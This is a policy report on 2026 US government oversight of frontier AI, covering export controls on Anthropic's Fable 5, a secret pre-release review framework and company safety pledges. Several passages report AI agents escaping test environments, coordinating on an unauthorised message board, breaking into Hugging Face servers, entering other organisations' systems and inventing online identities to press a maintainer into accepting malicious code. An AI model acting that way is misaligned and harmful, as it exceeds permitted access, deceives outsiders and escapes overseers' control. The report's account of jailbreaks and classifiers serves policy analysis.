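Export law fits model weights fairly well because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Ordinary users send prompts over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes Lutnick's application of the law to the "mere usage" of a model as new.

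He relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

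Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Export controls already cover intangible technology, including information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify. If Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop Fable 5 from producing such code, Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by Loveless, also set out a case for stopping the exports first and examining the technical merits later.

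Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on large numbers of answers from a better one. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. A foreign company that queried Fable 5 for long enough could perhaps obtain much of the model's ability without seeing the weights, which would make access to the model look more like a transfer of technology.

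The opposing arguments are stronger for ordinary users. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

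The distillation argument is hard to reconcile with the existing rule that excludes object code from deemed exports. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that if this laborious process does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model one. The theory that Fable 5's answers were themselves controlled technology does not fit Lutnick's letter well either, because he restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not identify which controlled items the answers would help anyone to make.

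The order's breadth is another weakness. Lutnick invoked a provision about the military intelligence services of a few countries to restrict everyone who was not an American citizen or permanent resident. He did not explain what those services could do with the models. Mayer Brown accepted that public reports of the models' hacking ability gave the finding of risk some factual support, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide restriction on these grounds.

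On this evidence, Lutnick had a reasonable claim to control which foreign employees could handle the weights, but a much weaker claim over customers, who made up nearly everyone the order affected.

### Procedure and free speech

Critics in Congress focused on procedure. Section 4817 requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed these steps (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office). They also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for reversing it.

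Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. This explains the usual practice for such letters but does not settle whether Commerce can skip the extra steps in section 4817 when it relies on that section.

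The free speech objections are less developed. The export regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and a separate sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars controls on "informational materials". Harvard Law Review traces both limits to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. But Lutnick relied on a different statute, so the sanctions law's limit may not have bound him.

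The exemption for disseminated software also fits Fable 5 awkwardly, because Anthropic sold access to the model without publishing its weights. But Commerce would have some trouble arguing both that giving people access to the model releases it to them and that a model open to the whole public was never widely disseminated.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued over the directive on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act. Anthropic did not join the suit, and Legion dropped it in July after access returned, according to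 its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court never ruled on whether using a model counts as an export.

### Recklessness, misunderstanding or retaliation

The administration publicly criticized Anthropic's conduct as much as its model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and a source familiar with the calls claimed that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. Officials had reportedly told the company that this release would be the first test of the June order, even though agencies had until August to design the review process. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety and described the export control as a last resort.

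Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials first called to ask for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been at a wellness retreat. The accounts agree that the government asked Anthropic to pull the model and that the company did not do so immediately. The dispute is over whether officials had given it enough evidence to justify shutting down a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

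They also disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon", and officials told Fox Business that it opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known.

Anthropic later said that Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The company said it tested eight other models and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the shutdown denied Chinese intelligence little that it could not get from a Chinese product. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion,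 but the government published no evidence against it.

Some critics saw the order as retaliation in the wider dispute over the limits Anthropic set on military use of its models. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first American company to receive that label. Anthropic sued, and dozens of researchers from its competitors OpenAI and Google supported it in a letter to the court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

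Two days after the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that he had kicked Anthropic "out of our building—forever" and wrote that each day proved him right. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticised the selective use of export controls against a "disfavored firm". Rozenshtein cited reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

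The treatment of OpenAI complicates the retaliation theory. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same weeks, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, calling it a short-term step, and no export order followed. Officials were therefore worried about more than one developer's models. Commerce also lifted its controls in less than three weeks, while the Pentagon kept its ban. Bad relations may still explain why officials went from a phone call to a compulsory order in one afternoon, but no public evidence shows that they invented the security concern.

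### The repair and CAISI's verdict

Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. The company sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak only gets requests within this margin past the classifiers, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a range of harmful abilities. Anthropic classed the reported weakness as minor and knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

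Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming.

CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not release the researchers' methods or scores, and officials had told CAISI in early June to pause its public reports. The public therefore learned of the researchers' conclusion only from Anthropic, whose safeguards were being tested.

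If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's testers at CAISI thought highly of the same safeguards that had led Lutnick to restrict the model. Their view and his are compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness. But CAISI's opinion of the old safeguards cannot have been the reason for the order.

At the July hearing, Kessler was asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He denied that BIS had acted on a phone call and said the bureau had evaluated the risk of the model spreading. When members of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. In S&P Global's account, he did not claim that CAISI had tested the reported jailbreak before June 12. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence by the evening of June 12.

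CAISI can measure how often a classifier stops an attack, but it had no agreed standard for how often was enough. Lutnick set no passing score when he imposed the controls or when he lifted them. His June 30 announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited BIS's evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. That chance depends partly on who the customers are and how well the developer monitors them, which a test of the model's abilities cannot measure. Testing before the release had not prevented the controls, and although a good report from CAISI may have helped Anthropic in the negotiations, it did not oblige Lutnick to lift them.

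### What Anthropic agreed to

In his June 26 letter Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without giving details. Four days later the company announced wider commitments:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign its own engineers to help with the tests.
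- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for testing, and take part in the Treasury's vulnerability clearinghouse.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for official tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

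The promise of early access is broader than the June order in some respects, since it covers safeguards as well as models and is not limited to hacking. Anthropic presented the commitments as its own proposals, based partly on existing work. But it announced them on the day the controls ended, and outsiders cannot tell how freely it chose them.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the weakness in Fable 5 would have scored low for added ability because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would at least have given the company and the government specific criteria to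 discuss on June 12. Anthropic also called for a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases.

### The threat after June

No second is-informed letter against an AI model appears to have become public by early December 2026, although BIS does not normally publish such letters. Officials have continued to mention the power. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order. Developers can still decline a review under that order, but they have to consider how Commerce might respond.

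In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported his claim that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, where he handles the government's relations with developers. Also in October, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its position on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

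Commerce returned to remote access in November, this time with a published rule. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the main provision on remote access requires a licence for advanced chips intended for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to such companies. Because the requirement applies to chips, which are plainly exportable goods, BIS did not need the contested theory it had used against Anthropic.

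## The unpublished review framework of August 2026

The June order gave officials until August 1 to write the rules for voluntary pre-release review. They finished on time, briefed a group of technology companies on the framework on August 4, and decided not to publish it. Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the briefing and spoke to reporters anonymously.

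### What the government has confirmed

Hess (2026) wrote on July 29, in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, that a final version was close, but that nobody outside knew what would count as a frontier model or whether the process would really be voluntary. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had seen a draft and sent comments.

On August 3 a White House official, also unnamed but speaking for the administration, said the framework "was complete by the deadline". The official said talks with industry had moved on to next steps and included "many more" companies than those three. Pressed on the framework's contents, the official said that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework,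 official says* reported the same confirmation but gave no details.

White House staff held the briefing the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Semafor reported beforehand that the leading developers had not yet seen the details, presumably meaning the final text, since three of them had commented on the draft. Axios reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been working largely from memory.

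The best evidence about the document comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. On October 30 the government gave the group an index of the records it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that one of them is a seven-page Word file titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The date supports the claim that officials met the deadline, and the length suggests that the framework is fairly general, because seven pages leave little room for test procedures.

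The index also lists a draft executive order on AI security dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing. The draft includes a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authorities. The administration has not publicly identified a legal basis for the framework, though it would need one only to make the process mandatory.

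### What people briefed on it described

Axios published the fullest account of the framework's contents after speaking to several people briefed on the August 4 meetings. Other outlets confirmed parts of it, though they may have relied on some of the same people. None of the sources could keep a copy, so the exact wording is uncertain.

They said a covered frontier model is a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Someone familiar with the briefing said the same in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

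This definition may be wider than the one in the June order, which ties the category to a classified threshold for hacking ability. It could, for example, include a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, which is also a national security risk. But no public evidence shows that officials test for this under the framework, or that the framework's wording replaces the NSA's threshold. In September companies were still asking how to define a covered model. One source told Axios that officials in effect expected companies to recognize a new frontier model when they were making one.

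A vague definition may work for OpenAI or Anthropic, which would probably consult the government about any major release. It is much less useful to a company slightly behind them, which has to guess whether its next model qualifies and whether to leave up to 30 days for a review. It also lets officials include a model they are worried about or ignore one they are not.

The security rules are more concrete. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Both protections would benefit developers by making their weights harder to steal. The logs could also show whether NSA staff were using a model for their own hacking operations instead of testing it, but only if someone outside the agency could inspect them. It is not publicly known who keeps the logs, who can read them, or whether officials must delete their copy of a model after the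 review.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a large concession, because AI companies use their unreleased models internally, which earlier proposals for regulating AI have often overlooked. The limit could instead apply to government employees, which would fit the June order's instruction to guard against misuse by insiders. The second reading seems more likely, but the reports do not confirm either one.

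Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. This could bring in expertise from the NSA, CISA and Commerce. But a developer may not know who can declare a review finished or what happens if the reviewers disagree. In September, companies still had no clear answer about how to approach the government or who would see their models.

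Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Results from a nearly finished model are more relevant, since further training can change what a model can do, and its safeguards may not exist until late in development. But late testing leaves less time to fix problems, and a developer that has already announced a launch date will be reluctant to retrain a model because of a problem that officials find in the last week.

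Public accounts also omit the list of trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. The answer matters in practice to the British AI Security Institute, which has tested American models before release since 2024. If officials treat the US government's 30 days as exclusive, the institute might have to wait until they end. In October, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments as an unanswered question.

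### Accidents before release

The preference for near-final models looks riskier after an incident at OpenAI in July. Models the company was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Outside evaluators reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 records of the agents' work. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

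OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another, according to Nolan. A government review in the 30 days before release would probably have come too late to catch it. Such a review might still have caught a tendency to break out of test environments, if the reviewers tested for that.

Government testers can have the same problem. On the day of the White House briefing, the British institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs. In the worst case, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), an agent invented online identities and pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately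 given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. High-security test environments could therefore protect outsiders from the model's actions, in addition to preventing its theft.

The final text did not include a process for companies to report such incidents publicly, sources told Axios. The sources did not say whether companies must report them privately to the government. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August, but no federal law required it to.

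### Leaving out open-weight models

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy said it exempts open-weight models. Axios added that the framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

The exemption fits the administration's industrial policy. On the day companies learned of it, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. Cheaper open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot had made that goal more urgent. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang is a prominent supporter of open models, had staff at the White House briefing. Huang had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before, though the timing does not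 show that he obtained the exemption.

Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, so in August officials could argue that the exemption covered few of the most dangerous systems. Chinese developers would also be unlikely to give the NSA unreleased models under any voluntary scheme, so the exemption mostly affects American developers of open models. Pre-release review could do the most good for their models, because officials who find a weakness after the weights are public can only warn people.

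The exemption also gives developers an odd incentive, because publishing a model's weights would take the model outside the framework even though the release can't be reversed. A company already undecided about publishing would have an extra reason to do it, though few would give away an expensive model just to avoid a 30-day review.

Open-model developers disagree about whether they gain from this. Some people told Nolan that companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Some open-weight developers did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

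### The dispute over secrecy

The White House has given little public explanation for withholding the framework. At Black Hat, Cairncross argued that a conventional regulatory regime would stifle development and be obsolete within 48 hours of being completed. He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" through which government and companies could exchange information and respond quickly. Flexibility is a weak reason for secrecy, because agencies regularly revise published guidance, though an unpublished document is easier to revise because outsiders can't object to changes they don't see.

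Security is a better reason for withholding some of the framework. Details of where officials store unreleased models could help a thief, and foreign governments could learn from a precise threshold which hacking abilities worry the NSA. Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms for participants, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis, but not for the classified tests or thresholds.

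The government withheld all of the records under three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 covers privileged government communications such as internal deliberations and legal advice. Bot Mutiny reported that the government claimed all three for the framework itself and said it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

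The use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the White House official's description of the document as unclassified. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, the file may contain a classified passage that officials left out of the company briefing, or the government may have classified the document after August. Exemption 5 is also hard to apply, because it mainly protects advice given before a decision, and officials had presented this document to companies as finished. The lawsuit allows a judge to test these claims. None of the text appears to have become public by early December.

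Critics of the secrecy come from both left and right. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, complained that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the tests. Publishing the full framework would only partly address her complaint, because the June order classifies the benchmarking process.

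Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. The signatories of the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), included Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours strong regulation, and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also wanted Congress to see the document before writing its own rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the administration had still not released the framework.

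The coalition's economic argument was that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Stan (2026) took up the same point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that has read the rules can schedule its tests and launch around them, and one that commented on the draft may have shaped the rules to suit its own practices. A company with access to the rules may also be able to tell customers that its model has been through a government review, while a smaller rival does not know how to apply for one.

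Accounts differ on how many smaller companies officials excluded. Forlini's sources said a variety of them attended the briefing, whereas *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their discussions. Both accounts could be true if officials included a few smaller companies.

The disadvantage is probably real but limited so far. Many companies with less advanced systems appear to fall outside the framework, so they avoid a delay that the leaders may face. Closed developers near the frontier that missed the briefing have the most to lose, but there is no public evidence yet that any of them lost customers or postponed a launch because of it. Officials could remove most of the disadvantage by publishing instructions for applicants and keeping the sensitive parts secret.

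### Reviews since August

The government has not published a list of any models it has reviewed, the review dates or the results. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said many conversations were under way with frontier model companies. But as DiMolfetta pointed out, his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had submitted a model. In September a White House official said work with industry on implementation was continuing.

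Protect Democracy stated in its complaint that new models were already "moving through the secret review process". But it had no access to that process, and in the detailed part of the complaint it made the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not know first-hand. It also had to persuade the court that its request was urgent.

The clearest cases of government involvement came before the framework was finished. In the later cases with a known delay, OpenAI presented the delay as its own choice.

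| Model | Dates in 2026 | Known effect on the launch | Who publicly took responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Limited preview June 26, general release July 9 | 13 days with access only for a small group of partners | OpenAI, citing a government request |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Announced July 21 | None reported; Google gave the government early access | Google |
| OpenAI's Astra | Released by September 9 | OpenAI paused some development in August | OpenAI |
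| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | September | OpenAI decided not to release it | OpenAI |

Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, reported that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on its tests. Astra was the first model to reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk on OpenAI's own scale, so it seems an obvious candidate for the new review. But the reports of the pause and the release do not establish that it was reviewed.

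In September OpenAI held back the next version because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. On the public evidence, OpenAI made that decision itself, although government testers could have influenced it in private. This makes it harder to attribute other delays to the government without direct evidence.

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, do not reliably show whether the framework applied. A card that names CAISI as a tester could be referring to work under CAISI's separate agreements with developers. Even a mention of the NSA would not prove it, because the agency had already helped test o1 in 2024. To make this clear, a developer would have to state that officials had designated its model as covered, or give the dates of the government's access period.

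### Whether this is licensing in practice

Conner called the arrangement a "new de facto AI model licensing system" in the title of his October article for the legal site Lawfare. He had made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he heads technology policy. He conceded that no single step had created a licensing regime, but he thought the administration now decided in effect what standards a frontier model had to meet, who got early access and when the public could use it.

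Much of his case relies on events during two weeks in June. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, every developer knew how serious the consequences of a disagreement with officials could be. On June 26, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model generally the next day.

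Critics on the right had reached the same conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, described the June order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cited the treatment of both companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute later said the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

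Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected more narrowly that a developer that refuses to hand over its model still cannot refuse the label "covered frontier model", which the NSA assigns using a test that the developer can neither see nor contest (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about the label, although the NSA would find it hard to assess an unreleased model without the developer's help. The label has no legal consequence under the June order, but another agency could cite it to justify using its own powers.

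However, a clause in the order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose licensing without a statute. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interpreted the clause as ending the idea of an FDA for AI, but noted that a later mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities.

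The clause means that the framework is not formally a licensing system, which would make it an offence to sell a product without approval. A developer can decline a review under the framework without committing an offence. The threat of legal action is a weaker safeguard in practice, because a court can rule only if somebody sues. A company that agrees to a request over the phone has little to challenge, and Anthropic chose to negotiate in June instead of going to court.

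Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 fairly well. OpenAI was ready to launch, officials asked it to hold back, and it waited until they were satisfied. It is not known whether OpenAI waited because it feared an export order, because it thought the request was reasonable, or both.

Anthropic's experience fits the description less well. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after a launch that officials had reportedly approved. A licence normally comes with published criteria, a decision the applicant can appeal, and some assurance that the government will not reverse that decision without a formal process. Anthropic had none of these protections, so the arrangement could be worse for a developer than licensing, even though it is legally voluntary.

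Conner's concern about favouritism applies whatever the system is called. He imagined officials secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard for a rejected applicant to show favouritism.

The evidence from the months since August is too thin to support a claim as strong as Conner's. The known cases of pressure come from June and July, before officials had finished the framework, and OpenAI described its later delays as its own decisions. The best test would be a developer openly declining a review and releasing its model anyway, but none is publicly known to have done so.

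## Company pledges made at the White House in 2023 and 2026

The August framework covers individual models shortly before release. Presidents Biden and Trump have also asked AI companies for broader promises about how they develop and control their models. Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, and six signed an accord with Trump on September 29, 2026. Neither president needed a statute to obtain these pledges or gave an agency the power to punish companies that broke them.

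### The July 2023 commitments

On July 21, 2023, Biden announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Longterm Wiki's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the eight companies that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

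The companies promised to:

- test models before release, using both their own staff and outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks
- share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with one another and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal employees
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
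- develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a sound recording or image
- publish reports on the abilities, limits and appropriate uses of major new models
- give priority to research on social harms such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change

Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company with no model more powerful than these could therefore sign and have nothing to test. The document set no deadlines or minimum number of tests, and no one was responsible for checking compliance. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

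### What the companies did afterwards

A year later, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies what they had done to keep their pledges. In *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but little meaningful change in transparency or accountability. She relied largely on the companies' own replies.

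Wang, Huang and colleagues made a more systematic attempt in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They used a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

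These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that published nothing about how it protects its weights would get a zero even if it guarded them well, and a company could score well by publishing a good policy that it ignored. Companies have some reason for secrecy, since details of a security system can help a thief, but they can safely disclose that an outside firm has inspected their defences. The average also includes companies such as Adobe and Palantir, which do not compete to build the most powerful general models, and some of the commitments fit them poorly.

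The scores also don't measure how much the pledges changed company behavior. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the White House event. The clearest sign that the pledges had influence is the pair of testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the AI Safety Institute in 2024, which gave government staff the access that the pledges had only implied.

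### The September 2026 accord

By September 2026, several developers had admitted that their models had broken out of tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Some company leaders had also suggested slowing frontier development.

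Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Elon Musk signed for xAI, and president Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The text fills one page, with a second for signatures, and consists mainly of "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) covers it clause by clause. The accord had no dates, but the companies and the administration agreed on some on December 3.

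| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed on December 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
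| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the other three groups and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

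The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to put the four layers into law, and committed to them whether or not that happens.

None of the four layers mentions CAISI, the NSA or any other government tester. Each company chooses its own outside evaluators, and their reports go to its board. The accord does not require companies to report to the government or the public. It also drops several of the 2023 promises, including those on protecting weights, publishing models' limits and sharing information with governments. It adds a requirement, absent from the 2023 text, that a named group of people inside and outside each company check whether its safeguards work.

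The value of the outside check depends on the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give them a favourable audit. It could also agree to leave the most serious risks out of its review, and customers might still read the result as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the gap she describes is clear from the accord's text.

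Agencies could help fill this gap. NIST and CAISI already write guidance on how to test models and report uncertainty, and an auditor could use their methods. The accord instead leaves updating the standards to meetings of the signatories. Six large companies meeting alone would not count as the kind of voluntary consensus body that federal policy favours. Smaller developers or customers might reasonably distrust standards written this way.

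### "Morally binding"

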